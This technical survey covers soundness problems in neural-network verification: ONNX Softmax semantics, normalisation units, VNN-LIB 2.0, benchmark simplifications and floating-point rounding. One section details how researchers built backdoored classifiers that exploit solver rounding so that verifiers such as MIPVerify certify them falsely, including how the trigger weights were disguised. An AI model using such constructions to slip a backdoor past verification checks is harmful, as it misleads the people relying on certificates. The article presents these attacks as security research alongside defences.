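Suppose a model uses opset 11 but the verifier has only the newer rule. If every input to Softmax lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the newer rule gives outputs of at least

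e^(−0.1) / (e^(−0.1) + 3e^(0.1)) ≈ 0.214,

and the verifier certifies "every output is at least 0.2". In the actual model, every output is about 0.083 when all the inputs are 0. Shape inference can't reveal the error, because all three readings return a tensor of shape [1, 3, 4]. A correct importer flattens the tensor to [1, 12], applies Softmax to the 12 numbers and restores the shape.

On a tensor of shape [1, 10], the usual output of a ten-class classifier, all three readings give the same result, so a developer who tests only on such classifiers won't see the difference. A similar problem went unnoticed in the part of ONNX Runtime that uses Android's neural network interface, NNAPI. The change *Fix some issues with NNAPI Softmax* added the missing flattening for opsets below 13. According to its description, the developers had overlooked the problem because that code accepted only two-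 and four-dimensional inputs.

Jajal and colleagues found that exporter failures correlated with unusual models but not with changes to the ONNX specification, which does not support the conclusion that version changes cause most conversion errors. But an importer without the old Softmax rule will misread every older model that depends on it, however rare such models are.

### Units in the property

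The input set can be wrong even if the network is right. Image classifiers usually receive normalised pixels, which a program computes by subtracting the average brightness of the training images from each pixel and dividing by their standard deviation. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. People care about a system u(f(e(p))), where e turns a real-world object p into numbers for the network f, and u turns the network's output back into something meaningful. The verifier analyses only f, so whoever writes the property has to translate it through e and u.

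Suppose a user wants to allow each pixel to change by 8 of its 255 brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the standard deviation is 0.2, normalisation makes the change five times larger:

(8/255) / 0.2 ≈ 0.157.

If the user enters 0.031 as the radius in normalised units, the verifier checks changes of only 0.031 × 0.2 = 0.0062 on the original scale, or about 1.6 brightness levels. The certificate is valid for changes of that size, but it is false if someone reports it as robustness to 8/255.

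A network with one input is enough to show the effect. Let the normalised pixel be x, with the original image at x = 0, and let the margin of the correct class be

s = 0.1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 0.1 − |x|. Within a radius of 0.031 the margin is at least 0.069, so the verifier answers "holds". At x = 0.157, which the intended property allows, the margin is −0.057 and the classifier makes a mistake.

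Colour images often have a different standard deviation for each channel. With deviations of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, a radius of 8/255 in the original pixel scale becomes about 0.157, 0.125 and 0.105 after normalisation. A user who can enter only one radius should take the largest, which is safe because it enlarges the set for the other channels.

The limits on valid pixels also have to be converted. If the mean is 0.5 and the deviation is 0.2, pixel values from 0 to 1 become values from −2.5 to 2.5. A tool that still restricts the input set to values from 0 to 1 discards every pixel value darker than the mean. Leaving out the limits would be safer, because it only adds impossible images.

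VNN-LIB constants are decimals and the language has no division, so a query can't contain 8/255 exactly. The user should round the limits outwards, for example by using a radius of 0.0314 on the original scale instead of 0.031. A better solution is to put the normalisation's subtraction and division into the model file as its first layer. The property can then use the original pixel scale, and the verifier does the conversion. The model file must also match the deployed preprocessing, or the deployed system will normalise twice or not at all.

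Even published benchmarks can omit the unit of a perturbation. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions of the VNN-COMP benchmarks. In these, an image benchmark gives its perturbation as 1/255, while a traffic sign benchmark lists 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 without a unit. The traffic sign values are presumably brightness levels out of 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 1 would allow any image.

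### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left undefined

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. It also had no formal semantics, which means no document defined exactly which mathematical problem a query represented. Roy and colleagues point out that nobody could therefore prove that a tool read queries correctly.

By convention, variables beginning with X stood for elements of the input, and those beginning with Y for elements of the output. The meaning also depends on the order in which the elements are counted. In a table of three rows and four columns, X_5, the sixth variable, is the second number in the second row if they are counted row by row, but the second number in the third row if they are counted column by column. Two of the competition's tools are written in MATLAB, which stores arrays column by column,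 so they have to reorder the numbers.

Users couldn't specify in a query which number type they expected the verifier to reason about, and a query could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users first merged them into a single ONNX file, so the verifier analysed a file that nobody deployed.

Users also had to negate their properties by hand. If class 1 should outscore both class 2 and class 3, the negated query is that class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1. If the user writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches only for inputs on which both do. Scores of 1, 2 and 0 for the three classes violate the property, since class 2 wins, but they don't satisfy the faulty query.

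Such errors are hard to spot in the files. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs. They recommend writing properties in a higher-level language and having a program generate the queries. CAISAR provides one such language, with types for vectors and a way to refer directly to a dataset. Another, Vehicle, includes array sizes in its types, so it can reject a size mismatch before verification starts. Vehicle can also connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system, but it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

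### How version 2.0 defines a query

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, so any program can decide whether a query is well written. Apart from a line giving the language version, a query that looks for violations of "y is at most 1.5" on inputs between −1 and 1 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
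  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The declarations give each input and output a number type and a shape. A type checker compares these declarations with the model file and rejects expressions that mix types, even the sum of a 16-bit and a 32-bit number, although a conversion between them could be sound. Indices such as X[0,2] replace the flat numbering, and a query can now refer to several networks, several inputs and the values in hidden layers.

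The model file caused a harder problem for the designers. A VNN-LIB query has no exact meaning unless the network does, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that ONNX describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence without a formula. ONNX also keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of everything about a model format that the query language depends on. The theory must define the number types with their arithmetic and comparisons, the shapes of a model's inputs and outputs, and the mathematical function that the model computes at each node. Given these, the standard determines what every query means, and only the theory needs an update when ONNX changes.

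In practice each ONNX opset corresponds to one theory. The query doesn't specify the opset, and the verifier reads it from the model file. If a query refers to several models with different opsets, the verifier should stop with an error. Otherwise it might, for example, compare an opset 11 network with its opset 13 replacement and apply one Softmax rule to both. The designers are discussing how to relax this requirement for compatible opsets. They also ask users to record the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, because the same query can mean different things with different models.

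The network theory shows where the definition of ONNX belongs but doesn't provide it. A verifier can parse and type-check a VNN-LIB 2.0 query correctly and still return a false certificate because it misreads Softmax.

Another risk arises because the standard matches a query's inputs to the model's by order and ignores their names, so that users needn't rewrite the query whenever an exporter renames something. Suppose a network computes y = a − b, and the user wants a between 2 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, which gives y between 1 and 3. If a new export lists b first, the verifier swaps the ranges, finds y between −3 and −1, and wrongly certifies "y is at most 0". The type checker would detect the swap if a were an image and b a short list, but not if both were single numbers of the same type.

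Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. This rules out contradictions between the grammar, the type rules and the semantics, and gives tool developers definitions they can use to prove their programs correct. It doesn't show that any existing verifier follows the standard.

### Support in the 2026 competition

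VNN-COMP adopted the new language within months. Ladner and colleagues list both version 1.0 and version 2.0 specifications for all 24 benchmarks in the main track. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track exist only in version 2.0, including comparisons between networks that version 1.0 couldn't express. PyRAT, one of the leading tools, gained support for multiple networks and inputs, but SobolBox accepts only version 1.0.

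Most tools could handle most of the new files, and they fell back to the version 1.0 file when they met an unknown construct. This is safe if both files describe the same problem and the tool reads the old one correctly. But the old file can't declare number types, and an answer of "unsat" doesn't show which file the tool used, so a user who wants to rely on the new definitions has to record that separately. The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 next year, which would remove the fallback.

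Agate's developer, David Shriver, described two limits on what the tool could import in his description of it. At the time of submission, its custom VNN-LIB parser did not support strict inequalities, so it couldn't read a query such as the one above. Agate also couldn't process operators whose output shape depends on the input, such as a slice whose end point the network computes. Over a set of inputs, such an operator can return tensors of different sizes, so a bound-propagation tool that keeps one interval per entry can't store the intervals in a fixed-size array.

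VNN-LIB 2.0 also defines a standard command-line interface through which a tool can report such limits, for example that it accepts only queries about a single network. Another program can then choose a suitable verifier without anyone having to look up the limits in a written description.

### The ONNX safety-related profile

A working group called SONNX is trying to supply the missing definition of ONNX, at least for a subset of operators. It formed in 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that by 2026 it had not announced a release date. The aviation industry is particularly interested because its engineers must show that onboard software computes what the trained model specifies. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the definitions of core ONNX operators sometimes lack critical details.

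*SONNX* (Jenn, 2026), presented at a conference on electronic design, describes the group's methods and first findings. Critical Software, a company that takes part in the group, has announced two papers at 2026 verification conferences, one of which describes a workflow for formally specifying operators.

A published profile would still need software that follows it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the approach promising, but says its practical use depends on qualified import tools, export tools and code generators. A tool is qualified when there is evidence that it works correctly, in a form that aviation authorities accept. The helicopter project currently hands over its model in standard ONNX. Its engineers then recreate the algorithm in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and extract the trained parameters with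 a Python script. This gives the algorithm a formal design, but the project must ensure that the script extracts the right numbers and that the new design matches the ONNX model.

### Networks rewritten to suit the tools

People sometimes change a network because verifiers can't handle the original. The proof is then about the changed network, and how far it applies to the original depends on the change.

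The VNN-COMP benchmark NN4Sys includes learned indexes, which are neural networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. According to the benchmark's description, this "switch" is inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported by them, so NN4Sys uses one larger network for the whole job. Because that network was trained on data rather than translated from the tree, its error can stay within the required limit on inputs where the tree's error does not.

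The benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image network, replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The only reason given is that earlier work did the same, but the change probably also makes the networks easier to verify. Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it computes a mean and a standard deviation from the current input, whereas batch normalisation in a trained network uses stored constants, so it only multiplies and adds. Given the values (3, 1), layer normalisation subtracts their mean of 2, divides by their standard deviation of 1 and returns (1, −1). Batch normalisation with the stored constants 2 and 1 returns the same. For (30, 10), however, layer normalisation again returns (1, −1), while batch normalisation returns (28, 8). The benchmark also uses shallower and narrower transformers, because full-sized ones are so hard to verify.

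Other benchmarks simplify for similar reasons. One uses a version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network. Another, on the stability of a flying robot's controller, replaces the robot's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, leaving ReLU as the only nonlinear function. A proof of stability for this benchmark applies to the approximated motion.

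Some rewrites preserve the original network and add to it. LinearizeNN, which checks an aircraft controller, has a property that relates outputs to inputs. VNN-LIB couldn't express this, so the network has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needs sines and cosines to state its property, which VNN-LIB also lacks, so its network includes those formulas. A proof for either benchmark covers the original network if the added layers express the intended property. But part of the specification is now in the model file, so anyone who reviews only the query will miss it.

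These choices make sense for a competition, which needs problems that several tools can attempt. They become misleading when someone cites the result as a guarantee for the system that inspired the benchmark. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a general gap between the implementation people verify and the one they run. They propose either verifying the actual program or showing that guarantees for the verified network extend to it.

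One way to extend a guarantee from the rewritten network to the original is to bound the difference between their outputs. If every class score differs by at most 0.1 on the whole input set, the margin between two classes differs by at most 0.2. A proof that the rewritten network always has a margin of at least 0.3 then guarantees the original a margin of at least 0.1. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the comparison as a query that declares both networks and searches for an input on which their scores differ by more than 0.1. But the verifier then has to process the original network too, including the switch or layer normalisation that prompted the rewrite.

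## Rounding errors inside the verifier

A verifier can use a valid algorithm, read both files correctly and still issue a false certificate because of rounding errors in its own arithmetic. These errors can make a verdict false even for the exact network, which is the function on real numbers that the model file describes.

### How rounding removes real values

Rounding to the nearest number can make a verifier certify a false bound. For example, suppose a verifier keeps three significant digits and checks a network that computes y = 0.667x for x between 0 and 0.6. The largest output is 0.4002, which the verifier rounds to 0.400. It then certifies "y is at most 0.4", although x = 0.6 violates it. If it had rounded the bound up to 0.401, it would have answered "unknown".

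The direction of a rounding error therefore matters more than its size, both for intervals and for a solver's feasible set, which is the set of points that satisfy all the constraints. An error that enlarges the feasible set can produce a false counterexample, while one that shrinks it can hide a real one.

Rounding errors are small compared with the number being rounded, but they can be large compared with the final result. On the three-digit computer, 1000 + 1 gives 1000, because 1001 needs four digits. Subtracting 1000 then leaves 0 instead of 1. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so above 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15) it can't represent odd numbers. Under the usual rounding to nearest, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

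### Solver tolerances

Optimisation solvers round too, and they deliberately accept small violations of the constraints. Gurobi, a commercial solver that many verifiers use, by default lets a constraint be off by 10^−6 and a 0-or-1 variable be off by 10^−5. In the mixed-integer encoding of ReLU, the constraint z ≤ mδ forces the output z to be zero when δ is 0. With m = 1,000, a δ of 0.00001 counts as zero but lets z reach 0.01. With m = 1,000,000, it lets z reach 10. An m that is too small excludes real values, so users may choose a huge one, which can lead the solver to find counterexamples that don't exist. Accepting small violations enlarges the feasible set, so it can't produce a false certificate by itself.

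A solver's tolerance for stopping early can make a verifier's bounds unsafe. Suppose a verifier uses a solver to find the largest value of a neuron, which is 100. The solver may stop when the best solution it has found gives 99.995 and it has shown that no solution exceeds 100.003. The verifier must use 100.003 as the upper bound, because 99.995 would exclude values that the neuron can take.

A linear solver's most consequential answer is "infeasible", which the verifier reports as "holds". The solver reaches this answer by combining constraints until they contradict each other, for example by deriving 0 ≥ 1. If it rounds while combining them, the contradiction may come from the rounding rather than the constraints.

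### A network built to mislead the solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that an attacker can use this weakness to make a complete verifier certify almost anything. Their target was MIPVerify, which passes its constraints to an optimisation solver. The simplest version of their network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and contains a very large weight ω, such as 10^17:

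A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B = ReLU(1 − 3A)
C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)
y1 = C, y2 = ReLU(1 − 2C)

For x up to 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so C is ω − ω + 1 = 1. The scores are then y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, and the first class wins. Just above 0.5, B falls slightly below 1, ω magnifies the difference, and C drops to 0, so the second class wins. A solver that computes ω + 1 − ω rounds ω + 1 to ω and gets C = 0 everywhere, so the second class appears to win on the whole input range.

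The researchers used MIPVerify to check whether any permitted input has a different class from x = 0.75. The correct answer is yes, since x = 0.25 does. They tried 500 random values for the slope of B (−3 in the formulas above) and, for each one, 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70. The solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all reported "infeasible" for every combination. These verdicts are false for the exact network, in which ω − ω + 1 is always 1.

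A weight of 10^17 would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the model. Zombori and colleagues therefore spread ω over 20 or 50 extra layers, whose weights multiply to ω. When ω is 2^54, the average weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50, and MIPVerify gave wrong results with all three solvers for between 92 and 99 per cent of the disguised networks, depending on the settings. At larger values of ω, it gave wrong results for all of them.

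They then used the small network as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch turns each predicted digit into the next one, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image. When pixels may change by up to 0.1, an attacker can always activate the switch, so 100 per cent of the test images are vulnerable. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38 per cent, the same figure as for the original classifier.

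Two ordinary falsifiers found the backdoor, one on more than 30 per cent of the images and the other on more than 90 per cent. When the researchers replaced the single pixel with a pattern of nine pixels, neither falsifier found the backdoor, and their success rates fell to those on the original classifier.

Zombori and colleagues also propose defending against the attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel, and their difference, which can reach about 10^8, is far larger than the 1 that the solver previously lost. In about half of the altered networks, this difference permanently disables the switch. In the other half, the switch still works but the solver can detect it, and the verifier exposed the backdoor on 98.3 per cent of the test images. The change did not affect the classifier's accuracy. The verdict applies only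 to the altered network, so the researchers suggest that an authority could approve that network instead of the original. They present the method as a defence against this particular attack and expect that others are possible.

### Which tools the attack misled

Zombori and colleagues briefly tried four other verifiers and described the results as preliminary. In 2025, Szász and colleagues repeated the attack on a different selection of tools, using the first 100 MNIST test images.

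| Tool | Method | Zombori and colleagues | Szász and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Intervals, then a mixed-integer solver | False certificates | False certificates |
| RefinePoly | DeepPoly, then a mixed-integer solver | False certificates for 33 of 980 images | False certificates |
| MN-BaB | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Not tested | False certificates |
| RefineZono | DeepZ, then a mixed-integer solver | Not tested | Solver error |
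| DeepPoly | Linear bounds | Not tested | Backdoor detected |
| DeepZ | Zonotopes | Not tested | Backdoor detected |
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN (64-bit) | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Not tested | Backdoor detected |
| nnenum | Star sets, linear solver | False certificates for 180 of 980 images | Not tested |
| Neurify | Symbolic intervals, linear solver | False certificates for all 1,000 images | Not tested |
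| ReluVal | Symbolic intervals | Not misled, small network only | Not tested |

RefinePoly starts with DeepPoly's bounds and refines them with a solver. DeepPoly alone didn't certify any of the images, but adding the solver produced false certificates. MIPVerify also relies on a solver to refine its bounds. It rounds its initial interval bounds outward, but the solver doesn't guarantee the same, so rounding errors can still affect the final result.

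According to Szász and colleagues, the pattern arises because the attack targets errors in optimisation, while bound propagation in the usual order of addition covers the true output. MN-BaB fits this explanation less well because it also propagates bounds. It adds a small constant in some calculations to allow for rounding, but the constant is far too small for numbers near 10^17.

A tool can detect this backdoor without rounding safely. According to Szász and colleagues, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignore numerical errors entirely, but they detected it because adding the numbers in their usual order happened to give the right answer. Both tools were misled by other attacks in the same study, which exploit the arithmetic of the deployed network.

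Neurify's failure may have a different cause, since Zombori and colleagues saw infinities and NaN values among its bounds. NaN ("not a number") results from an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity, and testing whether it is larger or smaller than another number always gives false. A program that returns "unknown" when the lower bound on the margin is at most zero, and "holds" otherwise, therefore returns "holds" when the bound is NaN. Returning "holds" only when the bound is greater than zero avoids this error.

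Verifiers still depend on optimisation solvers. Three of the four highest-ranked tools in the 2026 competition (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT) list the solver Gurobi as a requirement, at least for some benchmarks.

### Contradictions on ordinary networks

The attack on MIPVerify needs a network designed to exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, asked whether an attacker who controls only the input can also contradict a verifier's result. They trained ordinary robust classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and searched for contradictions in three steps.

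1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10^−7 or less would have changed the verdict.
2. They used MIPVerify to find a permitted image on which the correct class wins by almost the smallest possible margin. By construction, this margin is very close to zero.
3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 to small patches of that image and kept those that reduced the margin when PyTorch ran the network. They continued for up to 1,000 rounds, always staying within the permitted set.

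A run succeeded if PyTorch misclassified the final image, contradicting MIPVerify's certification that no permitted image could be misclassified. The researchers tested 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution. Of these 320 cases, 82 succeeded, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10. The most vulnerable implementation used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. It had 7 of the successes on MNIST and 25 of those on CIFAR10. Many runs failed because MIPVerify ran out of time in the second step, before the search got close enough to the boundary.

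Much of the disagreement may come from PyTorch's rounding, because PyTorch ran the classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic while Gurobi computes in 64-bit. The results therefore don't show how often MIPVerify was wrong about the exact network. Evaluating the 82 images in exact arithmetic would separate PyTorch's errors from the verifier's. The results do show that a tiny error from either source can change the classification of a certified image, because a complete verifier certifies even images whose worst margin is barely positive.

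The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove such a small margin. Loose bounds no longer prevent false certification if the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron stays at exactly zero on the permitted inputs, with no margin, and the predicted class depends on whether it does. CROWN certified the network, but the researchers found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. They attribute this to a common shortcut in which verifiers merge consecutive layers into one. The merged weights are mathematically equivalent, but computing with them produces different rounding errors.

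### A Lipschitz constant of zero

Very small numbers can cause false certificates too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give an example with one input x and two scores,

y1 = t·x and y2 = −t·x,

where t is about 1.18 × 10^−38, the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision. The first class wins when x is positive and the second when x is negative.

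They tested a certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that computes a Lipschitz constant L for the difference between each pair of scores. It certifies an output against input changes of size ε if the winning score exceeds every other score by more than εL. In this network, the difference is 2tx, so the correct L is 2t, or about 2.35 × 10^−38. At x = 1 the first class wins by 2t, so the condition holds for every ε below 1. This is exactly right, because the winner changes at x = 0.

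The existing certifier computed L = 0, probably because squaring 2t gives about 5.5 × 10^−76, which the 32-bit format rounds to zero. Any positive margin exceeds ε × 0, so the certifier certified the output as robust to changes of any size. At x = 1 it would accept ε = 2, even though x = −1 belongs to the other class.

Tobler and colleagues' certifier computes L as about 7.28 × 10^−12, which is safe but far too large. The excess comes from its square root routine. To find the root of a number s below 1, the routine starts with the guess r = 1 and repeatedly replaces r with the average of r and s/r, stopping when the guess changes by no more than 10^−11. The guesses are never below the true root, so the routine can stop at any time and still return a safe upper bound. Here s is almost zero, so each step halves the guess, and the routine stops at 2^−37, or about 7.28 × 10^−12. With this L,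 the certifier accepts the output at x = 1 only for ε below about 3 × 10^−27, so in practice it does not certify the network.

Leino's certifier has another weakness that higher numerical precision would not fix. It uses the power method to estimate the maximum amount each layer can stretch a vector. The method starts with one vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the layer's matrix and the matrix's transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. No vector can stretch by more than the maximum, so the estimate approaches the maximum from below. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the maximum is 2. Starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, all too low to be sound upper bounds. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum from above. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

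A safeguard against division by zero made the underestimate worse. The program added 10^−9 to each vector's length before dividing by it, which shrinks vectors that are already very short. The researchers exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer in an MNIST classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that the model was correct and robust to changes of up to 1.58 on 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of these certified images.

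### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their program in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about code. Their proof covers the calculation of the Lipschitz constants and the final test. It shows that if the program certifies an output vector for a distance ε, every input that produces this vector keeps its class under any change of Euclidean length up to ε. The program represents real numbers as exact fractions, so ordinary rounding can't invalidate the result.

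The proof takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, which Dafny accepts without proof. These are well-established theorems, but an error in writing one down would undermine the proof. Users also have to trust Dafny itself, its compiler and the code that loads the network's weights.

The guarantee covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add in each layer. It also assumes that the output vector is exact. In practice, the program that computes the vector rounds, and the researchers leave this rounding error to future work.

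### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after each operation. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 then becomes the interval [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2], which contains the correct answer, 1. A verifier could therefore no longer prove that C is zero in the network that caused MIPVerify's error. Szász and colleagues confirm that interval arithmetic with outward rounding contains the exact sum whatever the order of addition. However, outward rounding widens the bounds and produces more "unknown" answers. It also slows computation, partly because standard matrix libraries round to nearest.

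A verifier can also round to nearest and widen the result afterwards. DeepZ and DeepPoly add error terms that grow with the size of the numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, they widen the interval for each addition by 2^−52 times the size of each operand, plus the smallest positive number the format can represent. ReluVal instead widens its intervals by a fixed constant, according to Zombori and colleagues. A constant of 10^−6 would be ample for numbers near 1 but too small near 2^53, where a single rounding error can be as large as 1.

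PyRAT is the only tool in the 2026 competition whose description includes a claim of soundness under floating-point arithmetic. Its developers claim "floating-point soundness on CPU" in the text that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. They add that PyRAT can also use graphics processors for large networks and for running several analyses at once, but they don't claim soundness there. PyRAT competed on a machine with a graphics processor, and an "unsat" answer doesn't show which processor produced the proof. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should run the tool on the CPU alone and record that setting.

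Exact fractions eliminate rounding, but the number of digits grows quickly. Squaring a 16-digit number gives about 32 digits, and 11 squarings give more than 30,000. Tobler and colleagues therefore cut the numbers to 16 decimal places after each round of Gram iteration and add a proven bound on the error this causes. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Once the constants are computed, checking an individual output takes about 8 milliseconds. For the MNIST network, the program certified 95.74 per cent of the test outputs, compared with 95.76 per cent for the unverified certifier.

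Exact solvers for mixed-integer problems also exist, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they would be fast enough for neural networks. The verifier would also have to compute the constraints exactly before passing them to the solver. If it rounds a neuron's bounds in the wrong direction, the constraints will not describe the network correctly, and even an exact solver could give a wrong result for that network.

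A cheaper approach is to let the solver round and then check its answer safely. Suppose a solver has to find an upper bound on x1 + x2, where both variables lie between 0 and 1 and 3x1 + 3x2 ≤ 1. Multiplying the constraint by 1/3 gives the exact bound, 1/3. A solver that rounds the multiplier to 0.333 would report a bound of 0.333, which is too low. The checker keeps the multiplier but accounts for what it leaves out:

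x1 + x2 = 0.333(3x1 + 3x2) + 0.001x1 + 0.001x2 ≤ 0.333 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.335.

This bound is valid for any non-negative multiplier, so an inaccurate solver can only make the bound looser. The check must use exact arithmetic or outward rounding. In a mixed-integer problem, the verifier has to repeat the check for every branch that the solver discarded, which requires access to those branches. Proof certificates extend this idea by storing the evidence for an independent checker.

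Interval constraint programming builds the safe arithmetic into the search. The solver keeps an interval for every variable, uses the constraints to remove impossible values, and splits an interval when it can't narrow any further. On the three-digit computer, the constraint 3x = 1 narrows x to [0.333, 0.334], which contains the solution. Rounding to nearest would leave only x = 0.333, and since 3 × 0.333 is 0.999, the solver would report that no solution exists. The method also handles curved functions such as the sigmoid, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables it has to split.

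Safety margins take the least work but give the weakest guarantee. A user might verify robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999, or require the correct class to win by at least 0.001. Jia and Rinard warn that such adjustments prove nothing by themselves, because a network can magnify a rounding error to any size. In the network that misled MIPVerify, rounding away the 1 changes y1 − y2 from 1 to −1, so requiring a margin of 0.001 wouldn't have helped. A margin makes the verdict sound only if someone has proved that the verifier's total rounding error on that network is smaller than the margin.

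## Differences between the verified network and the deployed one

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors proves a property of the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network may violate that property because the computer running it rounds its calculations.

### The environment as part of the problem

Szász and colleagues describe a deployed network as a function of the model, the input and the environment in which the model runs. The environment includes the precision of the numbers, the order of the operations, the hardware and the software library. If F(x, E) is the output that a model computes for the input x in the environment E, the verifier has to prove that

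s(F(x, E)) > 0 for every x in C and every E in which the network may run.

A model file doesn't fully specify how the deployed network computes its output. Most networks in VNN-COMP use 32-bit constants, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the ONNX format doesn't prescribe the order of arithmetic operations. The order can vary even on one machine, because graphics processors often split a long sum among many cores and combine the partial sums as they become available. Two runs on the same input can therefore give slightly different outputs. A proof for such a machine has to cover every order that can occur.

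A verifier has theoretical soundness if every property it reports as holding is true of the exact network. It has deployment soundness, which Szász and colleagues call practical soundness, if every such property is true of the deployed network in all the permitted environments. The deployed problem is harder in most respects, but it is smaller in one, because the network can only receive inputs that its number format can represent.

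### Sums that depend on precision and order

The calculation 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. The 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, so it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. The 64-bit format represents 2^24 + 1 exactly.

The order of addition can change the result even at the same precision. Suppose a network's output y is the sum of 1, 1, 2^53 and −2^53, which is exactly 2. The table shows what a 64-bit machine computes for three orders of addition, and what interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives if the verifier adds in the same order as the machine.

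| Order of addition | Result on the machine | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| ((1 + 1) + 2^53) − 2^53 | 2 | [2, 2] |
| ((2^53 + 1) + 1) − 2^53 | 0 | [0, 4] |
| ((2^53 + 1) − 2^53) + 1 | 1 | [1, 3] |

All three intervals contain the exact answer, so a verifier that uses any of them is theoretically sound for this sum. But a verifier that adds in the first order certifies "y is at least 1", which is true of the exact network, whose output is 2, but false of a deployed network that adds in the second order and outputs 0. A property can also be true only of the deployed network, as "y is at most 1" is here.

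Szász and colleagues prove that the methods that currently provide theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis and its variants, share this weakness. The intervals do contain the machine's result when the verifier adds in the machine's order and rounds outward to the machine's precision, as each row of the table illustrates. Rounding to nearest gives a value between the one rounded down and the one rounded up, so if the inputs to an operation lie inside their intervals, the rounded result lies inside the interval computed for it. The same argument applies to every later operation.

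A verifier can cover two precisions by rounding outward in the lower one. For example, in the 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds outward to the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains both the 32-bit result of 0 and the 64-bit result of 1. A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic gets [1, 1], which does not contain the 32-bit result.

Covering every order of addition is much harder. Even if a + b and b + a count as the same, there are 15 ways to add four numbers and 34,459,425 ways to add ten. Each neuron in the first layer of an MNIST classifier often adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues argue that deployment soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness.

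A verifier can avoid listing the orders by using a bound on the total rounding error. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard one for a sum of n numbers:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|x1| + … + |xn|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (2^−53 in the 64-bit format and 2^−24 in the 32-bit format), and (n − 1)u must be below 1. The derivation in *TAO* assumes that the terms are added from left to right. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a close variant for products of weights and inputs and notes that it holds for any order of addition.

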